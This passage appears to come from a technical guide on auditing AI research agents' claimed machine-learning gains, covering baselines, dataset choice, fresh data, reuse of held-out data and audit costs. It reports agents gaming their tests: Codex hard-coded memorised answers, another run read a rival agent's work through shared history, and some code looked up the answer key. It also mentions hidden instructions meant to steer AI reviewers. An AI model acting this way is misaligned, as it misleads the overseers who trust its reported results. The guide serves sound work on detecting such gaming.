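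An auditor needs to interpret the fraction of a gain that a simple substitute recovers as carefully as the strength of a simple baseline. A better learning rate might recover 90% of a new optimizer's gain, but the optimizer could still be worth using if it added the last 10% without requiring extra resources. Choosing these substitutes takes more judgment than fitting boosted trees to tabular data. Nobody has tested how well a language model chooses them, and an auditor can run only the baselines it identifies.

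## Testing on more datasets and on fresh data

So far the auditor has compared the new loss with alternatives on one dataset, which the agent chose. The auditor can also run the comparison on other datasets of the same kind to see how far a gain extends. To check whether the agent fitted its method to its own test, the auditor can collect fresh data for the original task or use examples that someone put out of the agent's reach before it began.

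The auditor should report results on more datasets separately from results on fresh data, because a method can pass one test and fail the other. A loss function that suits one hospital's X-rays will do equally well on new X-rays from that hospital, but it may not help anywhere else. If an agent chose its settings by watching the test score, its loss function may still help on many datasets, but by less than the agent reported.

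### How the choice of datasets picks the winner

Papers on forecasting typically use three to six datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 methods on 13 datasets and then on subsets of them. When four datasets were chosen to favor each method in turn, 6 of the 13 methods ranked first and 10 ranked in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

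This may be why so many long-term forecasting models have been reported as the best. The papers that introduced PatchTST and two later models, TimeMixer and TimeXer, each reported that the new model won more than 80% of its comparisons. In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tuned these three models, plus a linear model and another Transformer, iTransformer, on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks. The five models' average ranks ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, close to the 3 that each would average if all were equally good.

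iTransformer had the lowest average error, 0.57 compared with 0.71 for the next best model, but nearly all of that lead came from one dataset of brain recordings. Without that dataset, iTransformer scored 0.48 and the three nearest models scored 0.49 to 0.51. TimeMixer failed to train properly on exchange rates, which pushed its average error above 2,400. When errors differ this much in scale, ranks or relative gains are safer than a plain average.

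Brigato and colleagues also built a hybrid model that beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, and they present this as a modest claim that holds up. The evidence is rather thin, because two equal models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, and the six models form 15 pairs in which such a split could appear by chance. The main finding is better supported. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the final version of the study, reached the same conclusion with eight models and about 5,000 networks.

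### Choosing the datasets

The best protection against choosing datasets that flatter a model is to write the selection rules first. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) did this in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, which compares neural networks with tree-based models, including boosted trees. They selected 45 datasets from real applications or realistic simulations, with at least 3,000 examples and four columns, and excluded images and time series. They ran about 400 random tuning trials for each model on each dataset. On training sets of up to 10,000 examples, the tree-based models outperformed the neural networks at every tuning budget.

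They dropped a dataset as too easy if a linear model scored within 5% of both a neural network and boosted trees. That rule suited their question, but it would be dangerous in an audit because it would remove the datasets on which simple baselines do best.

Someone also has to apply the rules carefully. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. Only 12 of the datasets that Grinsztajn and colleagues had used met the new criteria. On the new collection, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees when researchers tuned each model and combined several tuned versions of it. The networks had also improved since the earlier study, so the choice of datasets only partly explains the result.

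An auditor could choose its datasets as follows.

1. Turn the scope in the claim record into inclusion rules. For the invented claim, these might require two classes of equal size, the same kind of input as the original dataset, and a prediction that somebody actually needs.
2. Set size limits. Erickson and colleagues accepted 500 to 250,000 training examples. Very small datasets give noisy scores, and very large ones use up the compute.
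3. Take a whole suite that someone else has fixed, or draw at random from all the datasets that meet the rules. The agent's model is more likely to have seen a well-known suite during its own training, while a random draw brings in more poor datasets.
4. Remove duplicates and decide how to count close relatives. The iTransformer paper reported winning a third of its comparisons, but 71% after it merged four similar datasets into one. Merging them is reasonable if the rule exists before the results do.
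5. Check for overlap with training data. Search the training set, and the data behind any pretrained network, for copies and near-copies of the test examples. If those data are secret, prefer datasets published after the model's training ended.
6. Record the exact version of each dataset, the split, the metric and the way of combining the gains. Erickson and colleagues found datasets with the same name but different columns, or even a different quantity to predict.
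7. Freeze the list before the first run, and report every dataset on it, including any on which a method crashes.

The auditor then has to repeat the equal tuning on each dataset. More datasets don't help against a fault that they all share.

Erickson and colleagues say that only removing duplicates and applying the size limits can be automated. A language model could probably apply many of the other rules now, but it should record its reason for every exclusion so that a person can check the decision.

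### New photographs for old classifiers

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to collect new test images for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test images for about ten years. If choosing methods by their test scores had fitted those methods to the old images, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones.

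Every classifier scored lower, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order hardly changed, and better classifiers tended to lose less. In percent, the approximate relationship was

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A gain of 1 point on the old images therefore became a gain of about 1.7 or 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three parts:

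fall = fit to the old test images + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance could account for only about 1 point of the drop. The new images were probably harder, because the newer classifiers' gains grew on them, and fitting to the old images would have shrunk those gains. The researchers could change the difficulty just by changing how many paid workers had to agree on an image's label. Scores averaged 2 points above the original on one version of the new ImageNet test and 12 points below on another, although the labels were correct in both. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old. Correcting it left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

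An auditor therefore has to run both methods on the fresh data and check whether the gain between them shrinks, because a lower score alone is not evidence that the agent fitted its test. The gain often won't shrink, at least if it was large and the agent saw only scores. Small gains are less reliable. Four of the top ImageNet classifiers scored within half a point of each other on the old images, but on the new ones the first fell to third and the fourth rose to first.

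Confirming a small gain also takes a lot of fresh data. If two models disagree on a tenth of the examples, distinguishing a 2.5-point gain from chance takes at least 600 new examples, and a 0.7-point gain takes nearly 8,000.

### Agents and their own tests

Results for agents that see only scores seem similar to those in image recognition. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents worked on improving models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred attempts. Scores on the data used for feedback stayed close to scores on held-out data. The feedback sets had at least 5,000 examples, which limits how much an agent can gain by luck.

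The researchers then gave agents the feedback examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. Of 102 saved models, 38 scored over 10% better on those examples than on held-out data, often because the agent had trained on them. Access to the answers inflated scores far more than repeated scoring did.

Bertran and colleagues also offer a check for cases where no fresh data exist. One model summarises the agent's method in at most 128 tokens, and a new agent rebuilds it from that summary and the training data alone. The new agent should be able to reproduce the original score if the method is good, but not if the score came from memorising the test. The check flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64 because the new agent could not reproduce their scores. The cheating was blatant, so the check may miss subtler cases.

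Apparent overfitting can also come from unreliable scoring. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, found that agents stopped improving between 24 and 72 hours if they made their own data splits and reported their own scores. The researchers then used fixed splits, hid the answers and did the scoring outside the agent's workspace. With these measures, the agents ranked on average at the 76th percentile of human competitors after 72 hours, compared with the 56th without them. Choosing the final model on a further, untouched set made little difference, so the earlier lack of improvement probably came from lucky splits and bugs, not memorised data.

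### The recitation study

Fresh data can also change which agent seems to have done better. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues gave two coding agents a task from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The agents had to write a program that reads an automatic transcript of a recording, identifies the verses, divides the text between them, and rejects recordings that are not recitation. The score is the sum of the three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

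In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 transcripts they had worked on. Codex's final error was about a tenth of Claude's, but Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude stopped, after 12 or 13 experiments. Much of Codex's later progress came from writing answers for particular recordings into the code, and its final programs contained 19 to 41 memorised verse numbers. This was easy because the scoring script printed the correct answer after each mistake, and the instructions didn't forbid it.

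For the second study, the researchers held out 107 transcripts and told both agents that they had. They also removed the answers from the error reports and gave each run an isolated workspace.

| Average error over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, all transcripts | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, transcripts the agents worked on | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out transcripts | 0.121 | 0.251 |
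| Held-out transcripts, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The memorised verse numbers disappeared, along with Codex's tenfold lead. Codex now looked worse, but only because one of its programs failed to reject one recording. The held-out set contained only two recordings that were not recitation, so that mistake added 0.5 to the run's error. On the other two parts of the task, Codex's programs were somewhat better than Claude's and more consistent. An auditor that dismissed Codex's work as cheating because of the memorised answers would have missed a good algorithm. Three runs per agent are too few to say which agent is better.

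The researchers changed four things at once, so the study can't show whether telling the agents about the held-out data stopped the memorising. It does show how hard it is to seal data. In an early, discarded attempt, a Codex run used shared version history to read another agent's unfinished solution. Claude twice saved notes for "future runs". In response, the researchers kept the held-out transcripts off the disk.

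They also used the held-out scores to choose the program for the app. That program's error of 0.079 may therefore be slightly too low, and a later comparison would need new recordings.

### Claims the agent never made

The scope field of the claim record shows whether extra datasets test the claim the agent made. If an agent claims only that its method wins on one dataset, a failure on another can't refute that claim. The recitation program has to work for only one app, so fresh recordings matter a great deal in testing it, and other datasets hardly matter.

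People usually want to use a new loss function on data its inventor never tried. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate tasks that test algorithms on such data. For example, an agent might develop a loss on two image datasets, and the software sets up the test on a third only after the agent has finished. The agents' algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on those the agents had used.

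In the invented example, the agent has withdrawn the broad claim that its loss function is better in general. The auditor can still test that claim for anyone thinking of using the loss elsewhere, but the result can't count against the agent's narrower claim.

The auditor has already tested the new loss on fresh data, using the held-out data from the tuning step. The new loss scored 73.4% there, close to the 73.5% the agent reported, so there is little sign that the agent overfitted to its own test data. The auditor now repeats the tuning and the final runs on the four other datasets it listed at the start.

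| Dataset in the invented example | Gain over the tuned baseline |
|---|---|
| Original | +0.7 points |
| Second | +0.2 points |
| Third | −0.3 points |
| Fourth | +0.1 points |
| Fifth | −0.2 points |
| Average of all five | +0.1 points |

The average is positive only because it includes the dataset on which the agent developed the loss. Under the pass rule for the broad claim, only the further datasets count, and their average is −0.05 points, too close to zero to interpret without a confidence interval. The agent might propose that its loss helps on datasets like the first, second and fourth, but that would be a new claim, which the auditor would need to test on new datasets.

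## Reaching a verdict and testing the auditor

After the last rerun, the auditor compares the results with the pass rule and gives a verdict. It can pass an illusory gain or reject a real one, and anyone who relies on its verdicts needs to know how often it makes each mistake.

### The four verdicts

| Verdict | When the auditor gives it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The results meet the pass rule for everything in the claim |
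| Supported in a narrower scope | The results meet the pass rule for a narrow claim already in the claim record, but not for the broad one |
| Not supported | The results fail the pass rule and are precise enough to rule out a gain of the required size |
| Undecided | Files are missing, the rerun failed in a set-up that nobody has shown to work, or the results are too noisy to settle the question |

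In the invented example, the narrow claim is not supported because the whole interval for the gain after tuning was below the required 1.25 points. The broad claim also fails because its pass rule requires the narrow claim to pass.

The results on the other datasets also count against the broad claim. What matters there is how much the gain varies from one dataset to the next, so the auditor treats the five gains as five measurements. Their average is 0.1 points and their standard deviation is 0.39, which gives a 95% interval of

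0.1 ± 2.78 × 0.39 / √5 = −0.4 to +0.6 points

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the variation. Excluding the dataset on which the agent developed its loss function, the interval runs from −0.4 to +0.3. Either way, a general gain near 2.5 points is very unlikely.

The agent reported its own score accurately, and the reruns came close to it. But the claim was about the difference from the baseline, and most of that difference came from not tuning the baseline.

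"Not supported" doesn't mean that the loss has no effect. A general gain of 0.2 points would fit these results, and the 0.7-point gain on the original dataset is probably real, so the auditor should print both intervals next to the verdict. Agents often mistake the lack of a significant effect for proof that there is none. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study of AI research agents in which 68% of 552 abstracts with null results contained this error.

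The verdict also depends on the threshold. If the pass rule had required only 0.5 points, the verdict on the same results would have been "supported in a narrower scope".

*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* also has an undecided category. It sorts agents' recorded test runs by whether their stored files support the reported success, contradict it or can't settle it. On AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate phone apps, the reported success rate was 61.0%, but the files support a range that starts at 15.9%.

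### Judging many candidates on the same data

Suppose an agent submits 200 useless methods and the auditor tests them all on the same held-out data. By chance, a 95% interval lies entirely above zero for 2.5% of useless methods, so about five would look like improvements. The problem gets worse if the agent sees each result and uses it to adapt the next method, because the agent is then gradually training on the held-out data.

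*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE for this situation. In each round, an agent proposes K changes to a system, and REUSE compares each changed version with the current one on a fixed set of test examples. The agent learns which change REUSE accepted, if any, but does not see the scores.

The comparison uses only the M examples that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the changed version is right on n of them, the p-value is the probability of getting at least n heads in M tosses of a fair coin. REUSE accepts a change only if the p-value is below a set fraction of

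δ = α / [t(t+1) × (m+1)(m+2) × C(t−1, m) × K^(m+1)]

where t is the round, m is the number of changes accepted so far, and α is the tolerated probability of accepting even one false improvement in the whole run. The rest of δ goes towards calculating a lower bound on the size of the gain.

The agent learns about the test examples only through these decisions, so the history of decisions determines what it proposes next. There are C(t−1, m) × K^m possible histories with m acceptances. REUSE divides its tolerance for error among all these histories, which accounts for any way the agent adapts. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests count the comparisons but assume that nobody used earlier results on the same data to choose the candidates.

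With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is 0.0016 in the first round and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three acceptances. The gain needed to pass grows much more slowly than δ shrinks. With 10,000 test examples and versions that disagree on a tenth of them, the required gain rises from about 1.2 points to 2.7, by Sun and colleagues' approximation.

They tested the rule on a forest-cover dataset. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no improvement on 50,000 examples that no method had used.

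| Rule for accepting a change | False acceptances in 30 runs (2,000 test examples) | Final gain in points | False acceptances in 30 runs (10,000 test examples) | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best of the eight | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Keep a population of top scorers ("Elite") | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Divide 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
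| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

Three other rules, modelled on existing self-improving systems, made between 18 and 72 false acceptances. With 2,000 examples, about a fifth of the changes that the two simplest rules accepted were false acceptances.

Yet taking the best of eight produced a final system as good as REUSE's. Its final gain measured on the reused examples was only 0.43 points higher than its true gain, or 0.15 points higher with 10,000 examples. This fits Bertran and colleagues' finding that agents overfit little when they see only scores. False acceptances may not matter much to someone who only wants a good final system, but they matter to an auditor, which has to judge each claimed improvement.

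The experiment covers one dataset and one rather weak agent. The equal division also avoided false acceptances, and with 10,000 examples it lost little of the gain, so an auditor with plenty of data may not need anything more elaborate. In either case, the auditor should count every submission and return only verdicts, not scores, while the agent is still working.

### How many errors auditors catch

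Researchers usually test an auditor by planting errors and counting how many it finds. Recall is the share of errors it finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

*DiscoveryAgent* presents a research system whose audit agents can search everything the research agents did. Its developers took 50 claims from a report on classifying variable stars and used Claude models to falsify 25 of them. They repeated this with five different selections. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. It achieved an F1 score of 0.965, where

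F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Its score fell to 0.268 when it had only the report and no logs or code. That is worse than flagging every claim, which would score 0.67 because half of the claims were false.

A score from a test with so many false claims doesn't apply to ordinary work. If precision and recall were both 96.5% on this test, the auditor wrongly flagged 3.5% of the true claims. If only one claim in ten were false and the error rates stayed the same, just 75% of its flags would be correct.

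The auditors did less well on the records of two other research systems, which were harder to search. In one case, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same validation data to select a model and to evaluate it. The records contained the evidence, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

In a second test, eight people each had an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper containing 36 planted ones. Four had only the paper and code, while the other four also had the logs and an audit agent. Those with the agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, and the others found 0.25. The abstract describes this as 14 times as many "valid errors".

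The study's methods make the result look less impressive. An average of 0.25 among four people is a single error, so one more find would have halved the ratio. The study counted only planted errors, although participants may also have found real ones. The group without the agent could not use any AI tools, so the study can't show whether a specialised audit agent is better than an ordinary coding assistant. Even with the agent, people found only a tenth of the planted errors. Human review is an easy standard to beat in any case, since reviewers miss most inserted errors and agree only weakly with each other, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

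The fastest improvement comes from economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark of how well AI verifiers detect errors in public policy studies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, caught around 30% of the errors. The best models caught five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in July.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper has several. The verifiers' confidence scores are also too unreliable to show when a person can skip the check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision separately by having an expert judge findings from Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. There is no precision figure for the model that reached 99%.

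According to an *Economist* article quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 AI-written economics papers it checked, and at least one severe error in 842 of them. How many of those 842 papers actually contain a severe error depends on how often the verifier is wrong when it reports one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that an auditor can reach any recall just by flagging more, so a recall figure means little without the rate of false alarms.

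### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant errors because nobody has a complete list of the real ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI papers. It measures the checker's precision by having people examine the problems the checker flagged, but it measures recall only on planted errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) treats a list of 91 errors in 83 papers as complete, so it counts any real error a model finds outside the list as a false alarm.

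Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. If someone changes 73.5% to 76.5% in a report, the logs still contain the true value, so comparing the two exposes the change. A real fault may leave no such contradiction. In the invented example, the untuned baseline has the same score in the output files, the logs and the report. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tracing numbers to their sources caught every inconsistency between a report and its files, but could not catch a result that was wrong in the same way everywhere. A language model flagged 23 of 25 such cases, though the researchers had constructed those too.

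Language models often write the planted errors, as in the DiscoveryAgent tests, and may choose the kinds of mistakes that other language models look for, which would inflate an auditor's score. Supposedly clean test material can also contain real errors. In the same experiments on automated audit, the auditor flagged some defects that the researchers had introduced by accident, including a report of a run that no file had performed. Counting these as false alarms would make an auditor look worse than it is.

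An auditor of machine-learning gains should be tested on planted false gains as well as altered numbers. A tester could give a baseline a new name, tune the renamed copy by trying 20 settings, compare it with the original at its default settings, and submit an honest record of the result. A good auditor should reject the claimed gain. It should also accept some gains that other researchers have confirmed, since an auditor that rejected every claim would catch every planted fault.

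### Reading the paper and running the code

In the study that Maier describes, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories wrote 936 papers with code and data, and one laboratory's agents founded a journal. The journal's AI referees, who saw only the text, caught the hidden flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts (69%). But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%), even though those versions disclosed the weakness.

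A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees had therefore overrated about half of the major criticisms and underrated a fifth of the minor ones.

An auditor can reach a verdict by reading the code alone. When the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found that none of them did what its paper claimed. One submission's code looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not significantly better than chance.

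Work in physics also supports running the experiments. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) describes an agent that reproduced calculations from 111 published papers and raised 88 substantive criticisms without being asked to look for any. It made 85 of them only after running a calculation.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good auditor's flags can be mostly wrong if illusory gains are rare. Suppose that 30% of agent-produced claims are illusory, and that the auditor flags 90% of the illusory ones and 10% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 270 of the 300 illusory ones and 70 of the 700 real ones. The share of flagged claims that are illusory is

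270 / (270 + 70) = 79%

The auditor passes 660 claims, of which 30 (about 4.5%) are illusory. Even for the same auditor, these figures change considerably with the share of illusory claims among those it audits.

| Illusory among all claims | Illusory among flagged claims | Illusory among passed claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 93% | 14% |

A flag on an agent with a good record should therefore prompt a recheck. If an agent has a poor record, considerable doubt remains even after its claim passes. The right-hand column also assumes one submission per claim. If an agent can resubmit the same illusory gain and the auditor's misses are independent, five attempts give it a 41% chance of passing at least once.

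### Keeping the auditor independent

An agent is a poor judge of its own work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that estimated how likely its study was to detect an effect. It counted one factor twice and got 23%, when the usual method gives 8 to 14%. In its self-review, the agent called this calculation its own paper's strongest contribution.

The auditor should come from a different model family, as in ARIS. In the system that Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes, a reviewer from another family reruns the study from its records before the agent revises the paper. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, averaging their scores is worth about

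n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only 1.8. Cross-checks by models from three companies, as in AGENT4SCI, are useful, but code that anyone can run is a better way to settle a disagreement.

The auditor also needs its own compute, so that the agent can't alter the software or limit which runs the auditor can do. The test answers must stay on machines the agent can't reach, since one agent in the recitation study found another's work through shared version history. The auditor should treat the agent's files as untrusted. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) mentions published figures with hidden instructions meant to steer AI reviewers.

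Finally, the auditor and the agent should not share a reward. Nobody should reward the auditor for passing more claims, or train the agent to get claims past this particular auditor. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of models trained with rewards from automatic checkers. How often a checker made mistakes mattered less than whether the model could find them and trigger them repeatedly. Random errors mostly slowed learning, whereas wrong approvals that a model could exploit made training stall or collapse. Likewise, if an agent learns which 10% of illusory gains the auditor misses, those could become most of what it submits.

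### Contesting a verdict

An auditor that rejects a claim may have a bug in its own checks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the automatic checks used to grade coding agents' rebuilds of old software. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model. They noticed one defect only because three models produced identical logs that differed from the official answer.

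The agent, or the person responsible for it, should therefore see the draft verdict and the code, settings and logs behind it. A fair procedure could work as follows.

1. The auditor names the specific result or fault that decided the verdict. It leaves out test answers and per-example scores if it will use the data again.
2. The agent has a fixed time to object. It can argue that the auditor misread the claim record, used a broken set-up, overlooked a file or misapplied the pass rule, but it can't change the claim or the rule.
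3. Each objection has to point to a file or include a test that the auditor can run.
4. A second auditor, from another model family, reruns the disputed part. It uses fresh data if the agent could have learned something about the old data from the draft.
5. The final verdict includes the objection and the reason for accepting or rejecting it.

The evidence requirement in step 3 matters because an AI auditor might give way to a persuasive argument. In the DiscoveryAgent study, one participant disputed a supposed numerical error and pointed to a figure. The audit agent then withdrew its finding because the two numbers measured different things.

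The auditor should report only problems that could change the verdict. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated check on the published files of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. Human authors could hardly answer so many flags, many of which may be minor.

In the invented example, the agent could reasonably object that the auditor's tuning ranges left out a value that suits the new loss. The auditor would then widen the range, give both methods the same number of extra trials and repeat the final runs with new seeds. If the agent proposed replacing the third and fifth datasets, where its loss did worse, the auditor should refuse, because the auditor had fixed the list of datasets before the first run.

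## What an audit costs and which claims to audit first

The auditor in the invented example trained about 300 models to show that a new loss function improved results by 0.7 points rather than 2.5. It can't train that many models for every claim, so it needs to know how much compute each check takes and decide which claims should get every check.

### Working out the cost

Most of the computing goes into training models. A fair comparison needs

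GPU-hours = hours per run × datasets × methods × (tuning trials + final runs)

Hours per run is the time one graphics processor needs to train and score a model once. If a run uses eight processors for an hour, it counts as eight. The datasets are the original one and any the auditor adds. The methods are the new one, its baseline and any other rival that needs a graphics processor, while trivial predictors and boosted trees cost almost nothing. Tuning trials are the settings tried for each method on each dataset, and final runs are the retrainings at the best setting with new seeds. The total is then

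cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + model fees + human hours × hourly pay

Model fees pay for the language model that reads the files, writes code and directs the runs. The table leaves out these fees and human time. Its figures are based on a price of $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Salunkhe and colleagues used for an H100.

| Invented audit | Hours per run | Datasets | Methods | Trials + final runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
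|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow claim only | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 20 + 10 | 30 | $60 |
| Narrow and broad claims, as in the example | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 20 + 10 | 150 | $300 |
| Three more rivals, fewer final runs | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 20 + 3 | 287.5 | $575 |
| The same with slower training | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 20 + 3 | 2,587.5 | $5,175 |
| Pretraining claim | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 20 + 3 | 46,000 | $92,000 |

Tuning takes 250 of the 287.5 GPU-hours in the $575 audit, or 87%. Halving the number of tuning trials would save 43%, while dropping one of the three final runs would save only 4% and make the result less certain. With three final runs instead of ten, the interval around the 0.7-point gain already widens from 0.4–1.0 to 0.2–1.2, and its upper end is only just below the required 1.25.

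The time per run varies far more than any other term. In the slower audit, each run takes 4.5 hours, the training time of the carbon-forecasting baseline in AGENT4SCI. The 14-model combination that beat that baseline took about 49 GPU-hours, so running it 23 times on each of five datasets would take about 5,635 GPU-hours for that method alone.

Costs rise fastest for claims about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. The compute for one run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so doubling both quadruples the cost of every run, including tuning trials. An auditor can instead tune on a model a tenth of the size with a tenth of the text, at about 10 GPU-hours per trial, and extrapolate the settings, as Wen and colleagues did for their largest models. This cuts the cost of the audit from $92,000 to $12,800, nearly all of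 it for the six final runs. But the extrapolation may work better for one method than for the other.

Human time makes up a larger share of the cost in small audits. If a person earning $100 an hour spends three hours confirming the claim record and handling an objection, that costs $300, five times as much as the computing for the narrow claim. The same $300 would be a very small share of the cost of a pretraining audit.

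### What similar work has cost

Model fees are usually modest. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents tried to reproduce AI tools for biology, and each attempt cost $21.06 on average, split almost evenly between model fees and GPU time. The cost depended heavily on the agent's model. An attempt to reproduce ProteinMPNN, which designs proteins, cost $31.24 with Claude Opus 5 and $7.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Checks on social-science papers can be cheaper. *PaperRepro* (2026) stopped its agents once they had spent $4 in fees on a paper.

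A much heavier audit is still affordable. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used a median of about 88 agents per paper. Ten sampled runs took a median of 22 hours and used a median of 126 million tokens, including text the models had already processed and could reread at a lower price. At the prices for Claude Opus 5 in *ReproBridge* (2026), that many tokens would cost roughly $100 if most of them were reread text.

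When experiments are large, computing costs more than model fees. *MatHarness* (2026) describes agents that simulate materials while other models check each step. The simulations took between 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours, or $200 to $2,000 at the rate above. Model fees came to a few tens of dollars at most, but this is an estimate because the researchers kept no running total. Model fees are also falling quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price for catching half the errors in their benchmark fell about 90-fold in a year. Computing has not become cheaper nearly as fast, so it will probably make up a growing share of an audit's cost.

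People's time is harder to reduce. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) identifies researchers' time as the bottleneck in rerunning social-science papers, because every set of files has its own structure and software. The auditor can at least make its findings quick to confirm. About half of the findings in Iversen and colleagues' audit of NeurIPS papers included a check that a person could run.

The highest published figures come from SAI, a reviewing company co-founded by Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. In July 2026, SAI reported on all 168 oral papers at ICML, which the conference had selected from 23,918 submissions, and said it had fully reproduced 105 of them. According to 虎嗅网, the median estimated cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and close to $2.2 million for the most expensive. SAI based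 these estimates on the cost of rerunning each paper completely at Google Cloud's public on-demand prices, not on its own spending.

The success rates also need care. SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in 8 papers and more than 40% in 34. 虎嗅网's account implies that both counts are out of 105 papers, but *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives a more specific base of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, which makes the shares 9% and 37%. Some of the failures also reflect SAI's own limits. The median share of claims reproduced was 28 to 30%, but it rose to 42 to 50% when SAI excluded experiments it had not run, had stopped early or did not have the hardware for. SAI sells reviews, so it stands to gain if published papers look unreliable.

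SAI's median cost estimate is more than 700 times the $12 that Salunkhe and colleagues spent on an average attempt. Much of the difference arises because SAI's estimate covers a whole paper, while Salunkhe and colleagues tested one claim per paper on a fixed compute allowance. An auditor that only needs to know whether one gain is real can usually avoid most of the cost SAI estimated.

Economics shows that checking can become routine. Its leading journals have for years required authors to publish their data and code, so Schwartz and colleagues could run a single workflow on the 4,452 packages they found for five journals. The workflow also tested how fragile the results were. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. Machine-learning audits will be harder to run on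 this scale because they often require training models, while most economics articles need only statistical calculations.

### Why checking costs more than claiming

Suppose the agent in the invented example tried 20 settings for its new loss and ran the baseline once. Those 21 runs took 10.5 GPU-hours and cost $21, so the $575 audit costs 27 times as much as the claim. If the auditor uses about as many trials as the agent did, then

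cost of the audit / cost of the claim ≈ datasets × methods

because the auditor gives every rival, on every dataset, the effort that the agent gave only to its own method on one. Auditing the narrow claim alone costs $60, or about three times as much as producing it. Agents that claim only what they have tested are therefore much cheaper to audit.

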